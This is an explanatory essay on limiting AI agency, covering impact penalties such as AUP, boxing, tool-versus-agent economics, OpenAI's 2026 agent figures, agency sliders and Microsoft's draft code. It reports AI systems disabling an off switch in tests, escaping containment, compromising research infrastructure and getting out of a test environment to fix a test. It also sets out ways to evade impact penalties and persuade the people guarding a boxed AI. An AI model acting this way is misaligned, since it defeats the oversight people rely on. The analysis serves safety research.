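Here R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn for extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has three extra goals, and if it does nothing, it could still score 10, 10 and 5 on them, or 25 in total. Breaking a machine that the second goal requires would change the scores to 10, 4 and 5. The total change is 6, so the penalty is 6/25, or 0.24, when λ is 1. Seizing control of the whole factory might raise the scores to 15, 16 and 9. The total change is then 15, and the penalty is 0.60. If the robot can finish its task without doing either, the penalty gives it a reason to avoid both.

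AUP penalises gains in an agent's future options as well as losses, because a rule against losses alone would allow the agent to resist correction. An agent about to be switched off can increase its options by preventing the shutdown, and AUP penalises that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 random extra goals by default. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its world passed every test. A simpler version, which compared acting with doing nothing for only one step, interfered with its off switch.

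| Behaviour to avoid | Ordinary agent | One-step AUP | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase for a reward, then putting it back to break | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

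The failure comes from delayed effects. Suppose an extra goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. So the penalty is based on a difference of only 1 point, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent gets all 250. The planning version fixes this by simulating what happens if the agent continues to do nothing.

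Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns but none for preserving the green cells, so damage to them counted as a side effect. The researchers used a single extra goal that another neural network had generated from random exploration.

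| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Building patterns, easier version | Higher | 28% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Encouragingly, the agent could do less damage even without a list of everything it should leave alone. But the benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the agent stopped moving when the penalty was too large. It could also do serious damage while it was still learning. The SafeLife experiments measured damage to patterns of cells, so they provide little evidence about whether AUP would stop a capable system from gaining power over people.

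### Gaps in impact measures

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several problems with impact measures, including the choice of what to compare the agent's actions with. If the comparison is with the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may save a vase for a reward and then break it to restore the expected outcome. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a self-driving car entering a bend, because the car would crash.

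It is also difficult to decide which changes matter. Almost every action eventually moves a huge number of atoms. An AI might calculate that its work will slightly shift the Earth and, over a billion years, alter the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be a smaller change. Designers therefore need to specify what people care about, though this may be easier than fully specifying human values. For example, people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event.

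Designers also have to choose the size of the penalty. They could start with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent becomes useful. This works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and if people can recognise the danger in time. The agent might foresee a delayed harm that people miss.

The agent calculates the penalty with its own model of the world, so a mistake in the model could hide a large effect. The agent may even have an incentive to distort the model so that its actions appear harmless.

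The most serious gap in limiting influence is that an agent can act through others. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent could avoid the penalty for gaining power by creating a second system that does what it wants but isn't under its control, or by persuading a person to act for it. Its own options might hardly change, while its effect on the world could be enormous. An impact measure based on the state of the world would avoid this loophole, but it would again need a list of the changes that matter.

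Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise AUP because it requires the exact value of every extra goal, gives no principled way to set the penalty and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They adapt its penalty to language model agents. This makes the approach more practical, but any such penalty still depends on someone or something noticing which actions are worrying.

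### Boxing, with people as the way out

Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel, such as answers on a screen. Confinement can fail for technical reasons, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in 2026. But even a perfect box leaves that channel open, so the AI can still influence the people who use it.

A system that only writes text can still have great influence through the people who read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played a boxed AI and tried to persuade another to release it. The person playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about trained operators, who could follow strict rules and consult colleagues, but an AI might also be more persuasive than the people who played it.

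Human readers also provide some protection because they can ask for evidence, compare an answer with other sources or refuse to act on it, whereas a robot arm carries out a command immediately. This protection weakens as people come to trust the system. An honest oracle will earn trust through years of accurate answers, and a misaligned one could earn the same trust by answering honestly until lying would serve its goals.

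Whether a boxed optimiser would try to gain influence depends on what its goal covers. AlphaGo Zero's goal doesn't extend beyond the Go board, so getting better at searching for moves gives it no reason to seek money. But an oracle whose reward depends on next month's share prices has a goal that concerns events outside the box, and it could score better by moving those prices. If it also understands how people react to its answers, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to seek more influence over them.

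A goal limited to one answer at a time would remove much of this incentive. Rubi and Johannes think such myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient. An oracle could still choose a self-fulfilling answer to the current question, though. Developers would also have to avoid selecting oracles for long-run accuracy, because that kind of outer loop removed myopia in Krueger's experiment.

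A sponge is therefore less stable than a dormant system, which has no goal that more influence would help it achieve. A strong optimiser with a little influence may be able to use that influence to gain more, and improving its search or its knowledge of people would make this easier.

### Zero, small and indirect influence

A system with zero influence on the world poses no threat, however intelligent or misaligned it is. But its influence has to stay at zero. If someone saves its outputs and reads them a year later, those outputs start to have effects.

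The claim holds for small influence only if "small" refers to the damage the system's outputs could lead to, not the number of bits. An oracle that can recommend only one of ten films is fairly safe, because its worst answer leads only to someone watching a bad film. If one bit could lead a general to launch a missile, improving the list of answers isn't enough, and people also have to restrict what the general may do in response.

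The claim is weakest when influence is indirect, because the system's potential effects then include whatever its readers can do. These effects can be large even if each reader responds only slightly. Suppose a million depositors see a forecast of a bank run, and it makes each of them one percentage point more likely to withdraw their savings. On average, 10,000 more of them will withdraw, and other depositors may panic when they see the queues.

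## Why do developers keep adding goals and tools to AI systems?

Removing a system's goals or limiting its influence protects people only as long as developers don't undo the change. The 2022 account of agency as optimisation plus influence predicted that they would, because weak systems are less useful than strong ones. Gwern Branwen had already argued this more fully in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. The "want" in the title is figurative, since most of the pressure comes from the people who build and buy the systems.

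The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed in 2011 that a very advanced AI could work as a tool and be extremely useful, yet much safer than an agent. By his definition, both tools and agents work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. A tool like this still optimises, but its influence is only indirect. Gwern points out, for example, that so many drivers follow such directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

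### People as the slowest step

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can speed up a process by improving part of it. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If approval takes half the time a firm needs to make a trade, better software can at most double how fast the firm trades.

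The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by dropping human approval. Suppose an AI writes a piece of code in ten minutes and a programmer spends another ten minutes checking it. Dropping the check makes the work twice as fast. If a new model writes the same code in one minute, dropping the check makes the work 11 times as fast. At some point, a firm might prefer an AI overseer that is worse than a person in most respects but much quicker. Gwern finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising because a high-speed trading firm can't have many people approving its decisions, so when something goes wrong, its staff may not understand the problem in time to intervene.

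Human overseers may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing the program's opening moves.

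Chess is a favourable example for Gwern's argument, because a bad move can only lose a game. In a power station, an overseer might slightly worsen average performance but prevent a rare disaster. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of such disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Acting in order to learn

The second half of the essay argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool on any task, and better where acting helps, if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

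Acting helps a system learn because it can choose which information to gather, and some information is much more useful than the rest. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the melting point of a new material, which is between 0°C and 1,000°C. Testing temperatures at random would take about 2,000 tests, on average, to narrow the range to one degree. Always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

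AI systems can make choices at several levels. A neural network can concentrate on part of its input or spend longer on a hard question. During training, a program can select the most informative examples, and an automatic search can choose the network's design. A system can also act in the world and learn from the results. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never appeared in those games. A robot that learned only from recordings of random arm movements might have no successful grip to imitate.

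These examples support a weaker conclusion than the essay's title suggests. A program that chooses the next temperature to test needs no access to email and no goal beyond finding the melting point. Attention, the mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others, is standard even in language models that only answer questions. So useful systems have to make choices, but many of those choices give them no influence over people. Gwern's argument is most relevant to safety when a system learns from the consequences of real actions, because it then needs the means to take those actions and usually a reward for results.

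A predictive model may not be a pure tool either. GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, but it imitated agents so well that Gwern took more seriously the worry that tools might learn to plan like agents.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason, which doesn't depend on competition. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they have. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act, much as the model in the paperclip story wrote a program that called itself.

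### The case for services and for science without agents

Eric Drexler reached the opposite economic conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a machine part, another estimate its cost, and a third look for faults. Together, they could eventually do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any of them having a lasting goal. Drexler accepted that agency has benefits but thought specialised tools would still win in the market. Someone buying a translation, for example, gains nothing if the translation system also has long-term plans.

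The difficulty is coordination, because someone has to divide a large project into tasks, pass results from one service to another and decide what to do when a task fails. If people do this, their speed limits how much automating the other steps can speed up the project (Amdahl's law). Software could do it instead, but then the services and the coordinator may together form a collective agent.

Bengio and colleagues make a narrower case for Scientist AI, arguing that science mainly needs explanations and predictions, which don't require goals. They still expect other developers to keep building agents.

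Scientists could still get some of the benefit of well-chosen experiments if the system estimated how much they would learn from each one and left them to decide which to run. How much this slows research depends on the experiment. Removing a committee that takes one day to approve a three-month drug trial would save only about 1% of the time. But if a program tests a million settings of a neural network in an hour, having a person approve each one would make the search impractical. The case for science without agents is therefore stronger in medicine than in AI research, where many experiments are computer programs.

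### What developers now allow

The 2022 account's main examples of systems with little influence were AlphaGo Zero, DALL-E 2 and GPT-3. Developers have little reason to give a Go program an email account, because it wouldn't help the program play Go. They have more reason to give tools to a language model, because reading and writing text is enough to operate most of a computer.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company's researchers now rely on language-model agents that write and run code, monitor training runs and fix problems with its research systems. Many researchers run several agents at once, and some agents start other agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

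Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, it was 3.1 times as long. The researchers would need more than three working days to watch, in real time, what the agents do in one. People can still check results or use automatic monitors, but they can't approve every action.

OpenAI published a second set of measurements on 18 November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the main results, which appear below with two of the September figures.

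| What OpenAI measured | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time compared with researchers' working time | 3.1 times as long | September |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person stepped in | More than half | September |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without help | 46% | November |
| Success at checking training runs | 79% | November |
| Success at complex coding for inference (running finished models) | 25% | November |

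Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. The September success rates come from an AI classifier and exclude cases where the outcome was unclear, so they are approximate. The figures also come from a company whose staff have unusually good access to AI and strong reasons to use it. But they are good evidence of how much independence a leading developer now allows its systems.

People still make most of the high-level decisions at OpenAI. Staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a model, while high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. As agents take over other work, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and hold back progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. This gives the company a reason to automate high-level decisions too. It aims to have an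 automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

So far, these developments support Gwern's economic argument more than Drexler's. Drexler was right that people would mostly delegate bounded tasks, but OpenAI's researchers use general-purpose coding agents for many different jobs instead of a separate narrow service for each. This is convenient for users, but an agent with access to a company's research systems can do damage far outside its task.

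*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers two explanations for why AI systems are becoming more agentic. First, companies make them more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. Second, developers couldn't keep their systems docile even if they wanted to, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The supplement cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

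If agency is only a commercial choice, laws or agreements between companies could reverse it, but if it comes from training for effectiveness, developers would also have to change how they train their models. The evidence for the commercial explanation is much stronger, because companies openly say they are building agents. The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed and gives only limited support to the training explanation.

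### Measuring and capping agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting agency directly. They divide it into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task, whatever each task requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person.
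- Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

They would control each dimension with an "agency slider", which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers record the model's activity in scenarios that involve one dimension, such as persistence.
2. They train one probe to read the level of persistence from this activity, and another to find a direction in the activity that raises or lowers it.
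3. The operator chooses a target level between −1 and 1.
4. As the model works, a controller adds or subtracts this direction until the first probe's reading matches the target.

In simplified notation, the change is

h → h + αv,

where h is the activity in one layer of the network, v is the direction, and α is how strongly the controller pushes. When α is 1, the reading moves by one standard deviation, a standard unit of spread. Researchers had already used similar sliders to change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

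Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and prohibit systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more to cover highly agentic systems. Sliders might be harder to fool than checks on a model's answers, because they read its internal activity.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and don't estimate the cost. Their approach also depends on agency being separable from intelligence, which the second half of Gwern's essay disputes. Researchers could test this by turning the sliders down and measuring whether the model gets worse at answering questions or only becomes less independent. Precise control may be difficult, as Arghal and colleagues found when they tried to move the goal in a model's internal map.

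The economic cost would probably come mainly from limiting independence, because a model that keeps stopping to ask questions makes people the slowest step again. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents running critical infrastructure could have little independence but high persistence, for reliability. That combination is risky if the agent has the wrong goal, because a persistent agent keeps looking for ways around obstacles. The sliders also leave a system's tools and permissions unchanged, so they wouldn't prevent an accident like Knight Capital's.

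### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed limits for its own models. Microsoft AI, the division that builds them, had already rejected an unlimited system with "high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI focused on particular problems and usually particular fields, a position close to Drexler's. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) treats autonomy as a danger to look for, including whether the company's most advanced models can do expert-level work such as AI research on their own and whether they can undermine human control.

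Microsoft's 15,000-word draft code of conduct followed on 14 September. Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. If it can't complete a task without breaking the rules, it should leave the task undone. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) explains that any violation counts as a failure. This is meant to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The company says it will put safety first "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026).

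The code limits how a model may pursue a goal, but it doesn't remove the goal or the tools. It should reduce a model's usefulness only slightly when a permitted method works, because the model can use that method. The reduction is larger when the only way to finish is to break a rule, as in some of the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed, because a model that obeyed the code would leave those tasks unfinished. Nobody has measured the reduction for Microsoft's models, because the company invited six weeks of public comment and plans to use the code in training only from 2027.

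The code's success will also depend on whether Microsoft can detect violations during training. If a grader misses a violation and rewards the finished task, the model learns that breaking the rule works. Microsoft also still faces commercial pressure. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants the company to be among those releasing the most advanced models by 2027, and said of the new approach: "There's no flat stop here. We have to keep developing."

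### A measured effect of restrictions

OpenAI's figures are a rare measurement of what happens when a company restricts its own agents. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a computing service it used for training. It restored the service with much stricter controls, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

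In the week after the August restriction, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, apparently because researchers had put most of the freed computers to other uses.

The restriction therefore left little computing power idle, but we can't tell from this how much useful research it delayed. The case also shows that a limit on one model can shift work to others. The limit still reduces risk if the other models are less dangerous, but a company that wants less agency overall would also have to limit what they may do.
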